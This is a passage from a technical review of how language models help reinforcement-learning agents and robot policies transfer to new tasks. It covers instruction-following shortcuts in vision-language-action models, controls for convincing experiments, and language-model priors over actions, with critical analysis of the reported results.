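where L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change between nearby states, Q_max bounds the value of any action, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of 2Q_max, which is the entire range between the best and worst possible values. It also assumes that the redrawn state is close to the right one, so it offers no protection if the language model chooses the wrong analogy or the generator fails to draw the object.

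The experiments gave the language model an easy task. In the main tests, the captions came from templates filled in with the simulator's own record of each object's type and position. In a further test, a vision-language model wrote the captions, and ASPECT did about as well, with 8.6 correct out of ten. But the vision-language model also received the object types and positions, and the researchers corrected or regenerated inaccurate captions.

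The main comparisons also do not include a hand-written mapping. A person could write "treat the duck as the box" in one line, and the rest of the system would presumably work just as well. The results therefore show that a language model can find a suitable substitution in simple cases, and that redrawing the scene lets an old policy use it. A language model should have an advantage over a fixed rule when there are too many new objects to list in advance, but these tests do not measure that.

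### Transfer without any text

An agent can also work out a new task from examples. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (*Vintix II*, 2026) trained a transformer with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks, from robot manipulation to driving and heating control. Its context contains no task descriptions, only observations, actions and rewards that either come from an expert's demonstrations or accumulate as the agent acts.

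Polubarov and colleagues tested the agent on 46 held-out tasks, on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% matches the expert. Given up to 2,500 demonstrated steps, it reached 102% on driving tasks, 100% and 92% on two sets of control problems, and 78% on managing the energy use of buildings. An agent can evidently transfer to many new tasks without any knowledge of language.

As with the other systems, the results depend heavily on what counts as a "new" task. About 20 of the 46 tasks use a familiar system under different conditions, such as the same buildings in other weather or other months. In eight of the ten domains, the agent did about as well when it started without demonstrations as when it started with them, so for many of these tasks, demonstrations and descriptions could add little. This resembles the earlier finding that even the true context is useless when one policy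 suits every version of a task.

The two exceptions were Meta-World and a set of tasks for a pair of robot hands, where the held-out tasks differ more in kind from the training tasks. Polubarov and colleagues cite arguments that it is unrealistic to expect an agent to adapt to Meta-World's held-out tasks without additional information. A sentence naming the task could provide this information, but Vintix II has no text input, so the experiments couldn't test whether a sentence could replace the demonstrations.

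All three tasks on which Zhang and Guo tested LLMDPD are among those held-out tasks, and their results are hard to reconcile with Vintix II's. After training on 45 other Meta-World tasks, Vintix II without demonstrations scored about 0% on closing a box and picking from a bin, and about 10% on inserting the hand. After training on three other Meta-World tasks, LLMDPD with no task context succeeded in 61% to 69% of attempts.

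The numbers are not directly comparable, because one is a return and the other a success rate. Without demonstrations, Vintix II also did badly on the three tasks that LLMDPD trained on, even though it had trained on them too, so the model itself accounts for some of its poor results. Still, a policy that completes two-thirds of its attempts should earn far more than random behaviour does. LLMDPD's set-up probably made the new tasks easier, perhaps because its observations included the position of the goal, which some versions of Meta-World hide. A success rate of 75% on "unseen tasks" means little without knowing how well a policy can do on them without information about the task.

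### Controls for a convincing test

Each of these studies includes some of the comparisons needed to show that a language model's knowledge helps with unseen tasks, but none includes them all. A convincing test would have the following:

1. A policy trained and tested without task context. Its score shows how much the scene gives away and how far general skills go. LLMDPD's version without either input is a good example, and it changes the interpretation of the headline result.

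2. Wrong descriptions at test time. Researchers can give the trained policy the description of a different task, at no cost in training. If LLMDPD closed the box just as often after reading about the bin, the gain from text could not come from understanding the new description. Success should fall, and ideally the agent should attempt the task that the text describes.

3. Random vectors in place of text. Each training task gets a fixed random vector of the same size and format as its text vector, and each unseen task gets a fresh one. This keeps the training tasks apart without telling the policy anything about the new task. A low score with one-hot codes would be harder to interpret, because their entries for unseen tasks are untrained.

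4. The same language network without pretraining. It should have the same number of parameters and train until it performs equally well on the training tasks. LLaRP's comparison comes close but differs in size. To separate knowledge of language from a generally better starting point, a further version could keep the pretrained network and replace the words of each instruction with arbitrary symbols, used consistently.

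5. A simple rule for reusing old behaviour. For each new task, the rule picks the most similar training description and runs the policy with that description. For a system like ASPECT, it would be a list of substitutions written by hand. A method that cannot beat such a rule may still be useful, but its success is no evidence of more than matching similar tasks.

6. New goals and new wordings in separate tests. The policy should face trained goals in new words, new goals in familiar words, and both changes together. TEDUO's design does this for goals and environments, and the same design would show how much of the smaller network's failure was a matter of vocabulary.

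7. A measure of what is achievable. This could be a policy trained on the target task, or one given a demonstration or the task's true parameters. ASPECT's comparison with full retraining shows that little room for improvement remained, whereas a score of 45% could mean either a poor description or a task beyond the policy's physical skills.

8. Enough tasks, chosen without regard to the results. If text made no difference, it would still appear to help on all three of three independent test tasks one time in eight. Researchers can get more from a small benchmark by rotating which tasks they hold out and retraining each time. They should then report the variation across tasks as well as across training runs, because hundreds of episodes on one task say nothing about the next.

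## When the policy ignores its context

A policy can ignore an accurate description of its task. Suppose every training scene with a drawer comes with the instruction to open it. A policy that opens any drawer it sees will match the recordings perfectly, so training doesn't teach it to use the instruction. The drawer is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training and lets the policy ignore another input. This is a scene shortcut, because the policy does the task it associates with the scene regardless of the instruction. A policy can also learn an instruction shortcut, where familiar words trigger a familiar movement regardless of the scene.

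### How much an instruction can add

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, derive a limit on what a policy can gain from reading its instruction. They consider a policy that learns by imitating recordings, each of which pairs a view v and an instruction ℓ with an action a. Training minimises the average of −log π(a | v, ℓ), which is large when the policy gives the recorded action a low probability. The lowest average that any policy can reach is the conditional entropy H(a | v, ℓ), which measures how uncertain the action remains once the view and the instruction are known. A policy that sees only the view can get down to H(a | v). The most that the instruction can save is therefore

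I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, stays the same if the action and the instruction trade places:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

The last term cannot be negative, so

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The instruction can help predict the action only to the extent that the view leaves the instruction uncertain, so H(ℓ | v) limits how much information it can add. If the scene always determines the task, the limit is 0 bits and the instruction adds nothing. If ten goals are equally likely in the same scene, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If a scene comes with "put the carrot on the plate" 95% of the time and "put the carrot in the sink" 5% of the time, the limit is only 0.29 bits. The robot's movement also reveals the task. Once the arm has carried the carrot most of the way to the sink, the image shows where it is going, so the instruction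 matters mainly early in an episode.

Xu and colleagues then argue that a network starting from random weights will drift towards the vision-only solution, because it is simpler and almost as good. This is plausible, but their proof doesn't establish it. The proof only bounds how much a policy can lose in training by neglecting the instruction.

### Training without the instruction

A removal test compares a policy trained with instructions to one trained without them. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on the four ten-task suites of LIBERO and on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran it with a policy of only 48.9 million parameters on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The table shows success rates in percent.

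| Source | Tasks | With language | Without language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| Lian and colleagues | LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Lian and colleagues | LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Lian and colleagues | LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Lian and colleagues | LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| Chen, Yang and colleagues | LIBERO-Goal | 95.8 | 9.2 |
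| Chen, Yang and colleagues | RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Chen, Yang and colleagues | RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 73.4 | 76.1 |

In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene. Without language, both policies fell to about 10% success there, the rate expected from picking a task at random. On the other three suites, the small policy lost at most 11.2 points.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the task from the policy's visual features at the start of an episode. Without language, its accuracy was 8.6% on LIBERO-Goal and more than 99.9% on RoboTwin 2.0. This comes close to a direct measurement of H(ℓ | v), which is near its maximum on LIBERO-Goal and near zero on RoboTwin 2.0.

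The policy's 2.7-point improvement on RoboTwin 2.0 without language may be luck, since training used a single random seed. The 3.2-point gap on RoboCasa is also small, because with 50 trials per task, chance in the test runs alone gives it a standard error of about 2 points.

The RoboCasa result differs from that of Sun and colleagues' kitchen study, which also used RoboCasa tasks but found that a policy without language rarely succeeded. The results differ because the scenes in the kitchen study did not identify the task. Whether a policy needs language can therefore vary between tasks and scenes within the same benchmark.

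Lian and colleagues believe that even large, varied collections of real recordings contain scene shortcuts. On two such datasets, the training loss was 0.13 without language instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, but the first is more than 60% higher, so the instructions evidently added information on these datasets.

### Instructions that contradict the scene

A removal test shows that a policy could work without language, but not that a policy trained with language ignores it. Testing for that requires an instruction that conflicts with the scene. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) kept each LIBERO scene fixed, gave the policy the instruction for another task that was possible in that scene, and checked which task it completed. Their main policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language-action model,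 which they ran for 21,350 episodes.

On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes, and in 74% when given only the content words of the instruction. When the instruction was gibberish or empty, it performed a default task, such as turning on the stove.

On LIBERO-Object, each target object appears with its own set of surrounding objects, so the layout identifies the task. When given the original wording, the policy completed the newly instructed task in 0% of episodes and did the scene's usual task instead. When the instruction was gibberish, it still completed the usual task in at least 97% of episodes. A single policy trained on all four suites followed the new instruction in 98% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal but 0% on LIBERO-Object.

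We would expect this from the information bound, but a second model, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, behaved differently on LIBERO-Object. It also followed 97% of the new instructions on LIBERO-Goal, but on LIBERO-Object it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. π0.5 still used the instruction, which had added no information in training, but not strongly enough to follow it reliably.

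Xie and Alanwar also deliberately tried to create a scene shortcut. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square painted in the corner of every main camera image, using a different colour for each task. The image alone now identified the task, so the instruction added 0 bits of information. The policy still followed conflicting instructions in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without the squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task indicated by the square only 7% to 8% of the time.

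They suggest that the pretrained language pathway already fitted the data, so the square could not improve the fit. When either of two cues is sufficient, the network seems to rely on the one it can use first. MINERVA, the policy that Sendai and colleagues trained with task labels instead of language, may be another example, because it relied on the labels even though the task can be identified from the scene alone in most LIBERO scenes. The bound shows where a policy can ignore its instruction without doing worse in training, and pretraining and the training recipe help determine whether it does.

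Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran a similar conflict test on four policies, two of which also learn to predict future images. When the instruction named a different visible object in a LIBERO-Object scene, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13%. The two policies also tested on real robots showed the same pattern.

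Simple linear classifiers could still identify the requested object from the network's internal features, so the new instruction had reached the network. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success in LIBERO-Object from 98.2% to 64.9%. A policy can therefore be sensitive to its instruction without following it, and a drop in success with corrupted text is weak evidence that the policy understands the text.

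### Words that trigger a memorised movement

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simple test that exposes instruction shortcuts. A robot faces a red object and a blue object, one above the other, and is told which to grasp, either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour. The policies' training covered all the objects and positions, but not the combinations used in the test.

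GR00T-N1.6, a robot model from Nvidia, grasped the correct object 100% of the time when the instruction gave the object's position, but only 5% of the time when it gave the colour. Guessing would have produced 50%, so 5% suggests that the policy was following a consistent but wrong rule. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the policy moved down when given that word even if the red object was on top.

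Another model, Being-H0.5, failed in a different way. It scored 100% for "top" and 95% for "red" when the red object was on top, but only 30% for "bottom" and 45% for "blue". It seems to have been biased toward the upper object, whatever the instruction. An average over all four instructions would have hidden the difference between these two failures.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied what policies do when they fail. The team labelled 381 episodes in which π0.5 faced an altered LIBERO scene or instruction. In 52% of them it repeated the movement for the original task, and in another 15% it performed another task it had been trained on. It met the new requirement, or came close, in 27%, and moved without any coherent plan in only 4%.

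The policy was using vision to guide the gripper rather than replaying these movements, but it was heading for the wrong object. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted the one now in the target's old place by 10 centimetres. The policy followed the shifted object every time.

The cause is similar to that of a scene shortcut, except that the policy relies on the instruction instead of the scene. If every recording of "put the bowl on the cabinet" shows nearly the same movement, the policy can choose that movement from the words alone, without locating the bowl. More recordings of the same kind did not solve the problem. As Chen, Hou and colleagues increased the training data from 25% to 100% of the original set, success with swapped positions or new goals stayed at least 34 points below normal.

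Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found both kinds of shortcut among six models. They requested a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the location of the scene's usual target. π0.5 and two related models mostly went to where the requested object had been in training, although it was now somewhere else.

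This result is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 nearly always went for the scene's original object. The studies used different combinations of scenes and requests, and perhaps different fine-tuned versions of the model, so no single percentage describes how π0.5 responds to a conflict.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also traced two routes by which the instruction reaches π0.5's actions. In the image route, the image features take in the object's name and pass on its current location. In the direct route, the part of the network that produces actions reads the words themselves. The unmodified policy reached a moved target in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model can evidently locate the object, but the direct route often sends the arm to the old place. In the original scenes, both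 routes lead to the same place, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict. The policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes there with the direct route blocked.

### Instructions about how to move

The tests so far concern which task the policy performs. An instruction can also specify how to perform it, such as by grasping a carrot by its green end. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested five models on such instructions. After each failed episode, they restarted from the same position with a new random seed, a written correction added to the instruction, or a correction that gave the opposite advice.

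For three general models, a plain retry succeeded in 28.2% of 390 failed episodes, compared with 12.8% with the correction and 11.8% with the reversed correction. For two models designed to follow instructions better, including LangForce, the rates were 11.2%, 6.8% and 3.4%, respectively.

The comparison with retries is somewhat unfair, because the corrected episodes kept the random seed that had just led to failure. The reversed corrections also kept that seed, so they are a better control. The true correction was not clearly better than its reverse for any of the five models.

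Park and colleagues suspect that the training data cause this, because an episode usually has a single sentence of instruction while the movements change from moment to moment. They retrained models with descriptions of the movement in each segment. The robot then moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% (chance is 50%) for models trained on the original instructions.

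However, task success did not consistently rise. The researchers also built tasks that require the robot to follow such details, for example by taking a stated path around a transparent barrier. No model did this reliably, including those trained on the richer descriptions.

### Making the instruction matter

LangForce rewards a policy for letting the instruction affect its actions. Lian and colleagues add 64 trainable tokens to a vision-language model and pass only the features of those tokens to the network that produces actions. The model processes its input from left to right. With the tokens placed before the instruction, the action prediction can use only the image. With the tokens placed after it, the prediction can use both. Training aims to increase

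log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

This difference is large when the action reveals something about the instruction that the view does not. In practice, the method approximates it using the model's own predictions of the instruction's words. The average of the exact difference is the conditional mutual information from the bound above, so the method still gains nothing from data in which the scene always determines the task. In principle, it can only make fuller use of whatever ambiguity the recordings contain.

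LangForce raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding only the extra tokens raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new training objective. On the 24 RoboCasa tasks, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On a real robot that had to pick up a named vegetable, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8% over 120 trials.

In APT, Xu and colleagues change the order of training instead. They first train the action network on images alone, using features from a frozen vision-language model. They then add the instruction through new layers and train the policy on both inputs. By then the policy has learned what it can from images alone, so further improvement has to come from the instruction.

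Xu and colleagues compared the same network with and without the image-only stage on a simulated pick-and-place benchmark. The extra stage raised success from 88% to 98% with familiar objects and from 56% to 84% with unseen ones. But any of the four objects in these scenes may be the target, so the instruction provides at least 2 bits of information with or without the extra stage. Avoiding scene shortcuts therefore cannot explain the whole gain. They also argue that an untrained action network sends back errors that damage the language model's knowledge, and this damage may be the more important factor here.

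They then tested both methods on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO in which either the objects swap positions or the instruction is for a different object in the same scene. The table shows the average of the success rates they reported for LIBERO-PRO's four suites.

| Policy | Positions swapped (%) | Another object requested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT, without fine-tuning the vision-language model | 20 | 18 |
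| APT, with fine-tuning | 27 | 28 |

LangForce was much better than π0.5 at following a new request but worse at handling moved objects. Xu and colleagues suggest that forcing the policy to rely on language may weaken its use of vision. APT improved on π0.5 in both tests when they fine-tuned the whole model, but it still failed in nearly three-quarters of episodes.

Both methods work with existing recordings. A more direct remedy is to collect or construct recordings in which a shortcut gives the wrong action. For instruction shortcuts, this means pairing the same instruction with scenes that require different movements. Chen, Hou and colleagues did this by mirroring or shifting LIBERO scenes and training on each recording alongside its altered version. With swapped positions, π0.5's average success on LIBERO-PRO rose from 36% to 59%. (Their starting figure is higher than Xu and colleagues',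 so the results are not directly comparable.) On a real robot arm, success at unseen positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials with the same number of demonstrations.

The policy must also be able to detect what has changed. When the researchers mirrored some scenes from front to back, the required movement changed but the images looked similar. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

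Scene shortcuts require the opposite treatment, in which the same scene allows several tasks. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, built a benchmark on this principle. Every demonstration has its own layout and set of distracting objects, and every scene offers several plausible goals. They also measure how often a policy completes a wrong task. If S is its success rate and D is the rate at which it completes one of the other feasible tasks, the language-following rate is

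L = S / (S + D)

On trained task types in new scenes, π0.5 had a success rate of 62.8% and a language-following rate of 87.6%. These figures imply that it completed a wrong task in about 9% of episodes and no task in about 28%, so following the instruction was not its main difficulty. With unseen object categories, its success rate fell to 26.4% and its language-following rate to 44.1%, so it completed wrong tasks more often than right ones.

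On the two-armed version of the benchmark, the general-purpose language model GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded 52.4% of the time with unseen categories, compared with 18.6% for π0.5, the trained policy. GPT-6.1-Sol controlled the robot through software tools and had no training on the benchmark. On the trained task types, π0.5 was ahead by 68.7% to 41.2%. π0.5 was better at moving the robot but had much more trouble connecting unfamiliar words to objects.

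Wilcox and colleagues' main experiments do not compare policies trained on varied scenes with policies trained on fixed ones, so they do not show how much varying the scenes contributed. Increasing the variety of tasks, by adding ten demonstrations of each of 736 further tasks, did not consistently improve generalisation.

The policy's design can also strongly affect whether it uses its context. Chen, Yang and colleagues' small policy uses the instruction to select 48 visual features per camera before it chooses an action. When it kept all 256 features instead, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 95.8% to 55.8%. Changing the instruction altered the selected features by 49.7%, but the full set by only 5.4%. The classifier could still identify the task in 91.4% of cases, so most of the failures came from the policy not using that information well.

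Zhang, Li and colleagues weakened a shortcut in π0.5 without retraining the model. At each step, their method blocks its two routes in turn to estimate their effects, then strengthens the effect of the image route and subtracts that of the direct route. This raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% in the Object suite of LIBERO-PRO when targets were moved.

### What a high LIBERO score leaves open

Lian and colleagues' policy without language averages 71.4% over the four LIBERO suites, compared with 96.5% for the policy with language. A policy can therefore achieve a fairly high average without reading the instructions. To score above 90%, it must distinguish the tasks in LIBERO-Goal, but it doesn't have to understand the words that describe them. MINERVA scores above 90% using task numbers instead of language. Its designers reasoned that if LIBERO mainly tests whether a policy has memorised its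 tasks, a task number should work in place of language. A policy that relies on task numbers cannot follow an instruction for a new task, even if it scores well on LIBERO.

A harder test does not necessarily reveal that a policy ignores its context. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) evaluates 17 policies under 42 kinds of change, including moved objects, altered camera views and reworded instructions. The policies succeeded 63.8% to 98.5% of the time under normal conditions, but only 33.9% to 71.2% on average when changes were made before the episode began.

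Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm, lowering OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% under normal conditions to 94.6%. But rewording leaves the goal unchanged, so a policy can pass this test by ignoring the instruction. In Xie and Alanwar's LIBERO-Object scenes, OpenVLA-OFT followed none of the new instructions. To distinguish a policy that understands a paraphrase from one that ignores it, a test has to keep the scene fixed and change the goal.

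## Using the model's guesses as a prior over actions

An action prior is a probability distribution over actions that comes from a language model before the agent has seen any reward. The agent starts with this guess about which actions are sensible and revises it as it learns from reward. Because the prior affects which actions the agent tries, it is much harder for a policy to ignore than a vector that describes the task.

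### Turning a description into a bias

*LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy et al., 2022) presents a general version of this idea. Most learning algorithms ignore the text that comes with their data, such as variable names. LMPriors passes that text to GPT-3, a pretrained language model, and uses its answers to bias the learning algorithm.

The simplest case is deciding which of two variables causes the other. An existing algorithm estimates the direction from measurements, and GPT-3 estimates it from the variables' names and descriptions. LMPriors adds the two estimates as log odds:

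log odds = log [p_LM(x → y) / p_LM(y → x)] + log odds from the data

The algorithm alone was right 58.7% of the time, GPT-3 alone 83.5%, and the two together 84.5%. The benchmark has only about 100 pairs of variables, so adding the data to GPT-3's prior got about one more pair right.

In reinforcement learning, LMPriors uses a language model's ratings to change the reward. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal near water, but the original reward included no penalty for entering the water. GPT-3 rated each distance from the water as good, neutral or bad, and the agent received the average rating as extra reward, from −1 in the water to 0.95 three squares away. Over 100,000 training steps, the agent entered the water an average of 2,917 times with the extra reward and 8,278 times without it, across ten random seeds. It found the best route in both cases.

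However, the prompt to GPT-3 stated that the robot was not waterproof and included sample judgements. Anyone who could write that prompt could instead have written a penalty for entering the water, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not that it needs a language model.

### Weighing the prior against learned values

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, combine prior and evidence in a similar way to choose actions. Their evidence is Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action, given that the agent goes on to succeed, is

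p(a | s, success) = p(success | s, a) p(a | s) / p(success | s)

The denominator is the same for every action, so it does not affect their relative probabilities. Yan, Song and colleagues use the language model's distribution for p(a | s), and assume that p(success | s, a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). This gives

p(a | s, success) ∝ p_LLM(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The exponential form is a modelling choice. A smaller temperature α gives more weight to the learned values relative to the language model's prior.

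The same rule follows from a different starting point. Suppose the agent wants a policy π with high value but pays a penalty for departing from the prior, so it maximises

E_π[Q(s, a)] − α KL(π ‖ p_LLM)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Let π* be the distribution given by the rule, and let Z = Σ p_LLM(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α) be the sum that normalises it. The objective can then be rewritten as

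α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π = π*. The rule is therefore the best compromise between value and closeness to the prior.

Suppose a household agent is looking for a phone. The language model rates the side table as the most likely place, but the agent has learned that in this home the phone is usually in the bin.

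| Action | Prior | Q | Probability at α = 1 | Probability at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the side table | 0.70 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Go to the drawer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Go to the bin | 0.05 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

At α = 1, the bin's weight is 0.05 × e² = 0.37, compared with 0.95 for the other two actions combined. At α = 0.5, its weight rises to 0.05 × e⁴ = 2.73, which makes it more likely than the other two combined despite its low prior.

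### Choosing from a shortlist

To apply the rule exactly, the agent would need the prior probability of every action. Yan, Song and colleagues approximate it by sampling:

1. The language model reads the state and the list of permitted actions, and generates k answers. A simple program matches each answer to a permitted action.
2. A Q-network scores these k candidates. It consists of a frozen BERT encoder and a small trained network.
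3. The agent picks one candidate, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α).

The last step does not multiply by the prior, because actions with a high prior already appear more often among the candidates. As k grows, the procedure approaches the exact rule.

With few samples, the agent's choices can be far from those of the exact rule. An action with a prior of 0.05 appears at least once among five samples with probability 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, and among 20 samples with probability 0.64. With five samples, the agent in the example would therefore go to the bin at most 23% of the time, while the exact rule gives 74% at α = 0.5. Drawing new samples at every step gives the agent more chances to find the action, but it will never find an action with a prior of 0, whatever that action's value.

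In the experiments, the prior was mainly used to shortlist actions. On the ALFWorld benchmark, α was only 0.01, so a difference of 0.1 in Q multiplied the odds in favour of the higher-scoring candidate by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The agent therefore almost always took the candidate with the highest score, and how strongly the language model had favoured it mattered little.

The shortlist also affects what the Q-network learns. In ordinary Q-learning, the value of an action depends on the best action available in the next state. Here it depends on the best candidate there:

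target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over candidates a′ only

where r is the reward and γ is the discount. The agent no longer has to estimate the values of dozens of irrelevant actions. But if the language model omits a valuable action, the states that lead to it will look less valuable too.

### How much experience the prior saved

Yan, Song and colleagues tested the method in three text-based environments. ALFWorld has household tasks with up to 50 possible actions and a reward only at the end. In Overcooked, the agent prepares a dish using up to eight possible actions. Frozen Lake is a grid with four possible actions. They used Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 billion parameters for most tasks and 14 billion for Overcooked's salad task, and set k to 5.

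When agents learned by trial and error, the method did better, averaged over five random seeds, than both the same Q-learning algorithm without a prior and GFlan, which fine-tunes a small language model as the policy. On the salad task and Frozen Lake, the language model could not succeed by itself, but its suggestions made learning faster. Adding the KL penalty to GFlan raised its performance to about the level of the shortlist method.

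The main claim, a reduction of more than 90% in the number of samples needed, is based on offline learning on the salad task. The agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering the salad and 0.2 for each ingredient it chops correctly. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a standard offline learning method, and behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions.

| Recorded steps | CQL | Behaviour cloning | CQL with the prior |
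|---|---|---|---|
| 1,186 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1.01 |
| 3,892 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| 7,571 | 0.32 | – | – |
| 11,939 | 0.32 | – | – |
| 23,869 | 1.33 | – | – |

CQL without the prior had not learned to deliver the salad after 11,939 steps, whereas CQL with the prior usually delivered it after 1,186. The size of this reduction depends on the baseline. Behaviour cloning did far better than plain CQL, and the table shows a reduction of only about 70% compared with behaviour cloning, though the true figure could be higher. Plain CQL got the best score of all with the largest dataset, but Yan, Song and colleagues did not report results with the prior on that dataset.

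The ALFWorld agents also attempted unseen tasks of the same general kind as those in training: picking up an object and putting it somewhere. The 7-billion-parameter model alone succeeded on 4% of these tasks. Using a Q-network trained offline to choose among five of the model's suggestions raised this to 46%, compared with 80% on the training tasks. Taking the suggestions from a 32-billion-parameter model, without retraining the Q-network, raised success on unseen tasks to 63%. There were only about two dozen unseen tasks, so each one changes the score by about four percentage points.

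A longer shortlist did not always help. With suggestions from a 14-billion-parameter model, success on the trained tasks was 73% with five candidates, 92% with ten and 73% with fifteen. The researchers suggest that longer lists are more likely to contain the best action but also include actions that the Q-network has not learned to score.

### Keeping omitted actions within reach

Multiplying by the prior rules out any action to which the language model gives a probability of 0. One remedy is to give every action some probability. *SoftPipe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for data preparation, where an agent chooses a sequence of operations, such as filling in missing values or rescaling columns, before training a classifier. The paper's convergence guarantee requires a prior above 0 for every action.

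The SoftPipe paper argues that fixed rules can exclude the best solution. On one dataset, a method that forbids two operations of the same type reached 94.6% accuracy. The best known sequence, which breaks this rule, reached 96.2%, and SoftPipe reached 96.1%. Over 18 datasets, average accuracy was 79.1% with reinforcement learning alone and 80.1% with the language-model prior added. Adding a separate model trained to rank operations gave 80.4% without the prior and 83.4% with it. The prior therefore added only 1.0 percentage point on its own, but 3.0 points when combined with the ranking model.

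Another remedy is to average the prior with the agent's own policy instead of multiplying. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, use a world model to search through possible future actions in text adventure games. At the start of each search, the probability of exploring an action is

½ π_learned(a | s) + ½ p_LLM(a | s)

In PriorZero, an action that the language model rules out keeps half the probability the agent's own policy gives it. Later steps of the search use only the agent's own policy, because the imagined states have no text for the language model to read. In four games, with three random seeds each, PriorZero learned faster or eventually scored higher than the same kind of agent without a language model. But PriorZero also fine-tunes the language model during play, so the main comparison does not isolate the benefit of the original prior.

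Fine-tuning can also improve the model's shortlist of actions. In *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Yan, Ou and colleagues (2025) store the actions an agent has tried and periodically train the language model to favour those with high returns. An action that never reached the shortlist has no stored record, so this training can make the model favour it only if the model generalises from similar actions.

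An agent can also receive the language model's suggestion as part of its observation and learn when to follow it. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) tests this in grid worlds, where 73% of the suggestions matched the best action. On one task, the agent reached 50% success after 120,000 steps with suggestions and 1.08 million without them. This approach keeps every action available, but the policy has to learn what the suggestions mean.

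How much a prior should restrict exploration depends on whether the prior is right. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) finds that language models acting as agents explore less when actions have informative names. This helps when the names match the rewards but does severe harm when they don't.

### Continuous control and cached priors

A language model can rank "go to the drawer" above "go to the bed", but it has no obvious way to rank two sets of joint torques. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, address this by choosing an action in words first:

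1. A trained network turns the numerical state into a short description, for example that the robot is moving quickly towards its goal. Training it takes 200 to 300 human-labelled states per environment, or about eight hours of work.
2. The system checks a cache for a similar earlier state. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it reuses the prior stored for that state. Otherwise, it calls the language model and stores the new prior.
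3. It combines the prior with learned values to choose a symbolic action, a_sym.
4. A separate policy, π(u | s, a_sym), produces the continuous movement u.

Caching the priors cuts the number of calls to the language model by a factor of 3.8 to 4.7. In an offline test on ALFWorld, performance relative to an expert was 0.48 without a prior, 0.61 with a new call for every state, and 0.62 with the cache, which needed only 26% as many calls. Reusing priors therefore didn't measurably reduce performance in that test. The researchers expect caching to work less well where similar-looking states require different actions.

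The results for continuous control are much weaker. On four simulated robot tasks, the method's average returns were 1% to 2% below those of soft actor-critic, which used no language model. On the cheetah task, for example, the method averaged 684.2 and soft actor-critic averaged 692.1. The differences are within the margins of error, but there is no sign that the prior improved final performance.

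The reported numbers also have problems. One table gives the method's return on the cheetah as 684.2, and another gives 755 for what appears to be the same configuration. On two tasks, the scores for a version tuned on ten examples are identical to those for soft actor-critic, including the margins of error.

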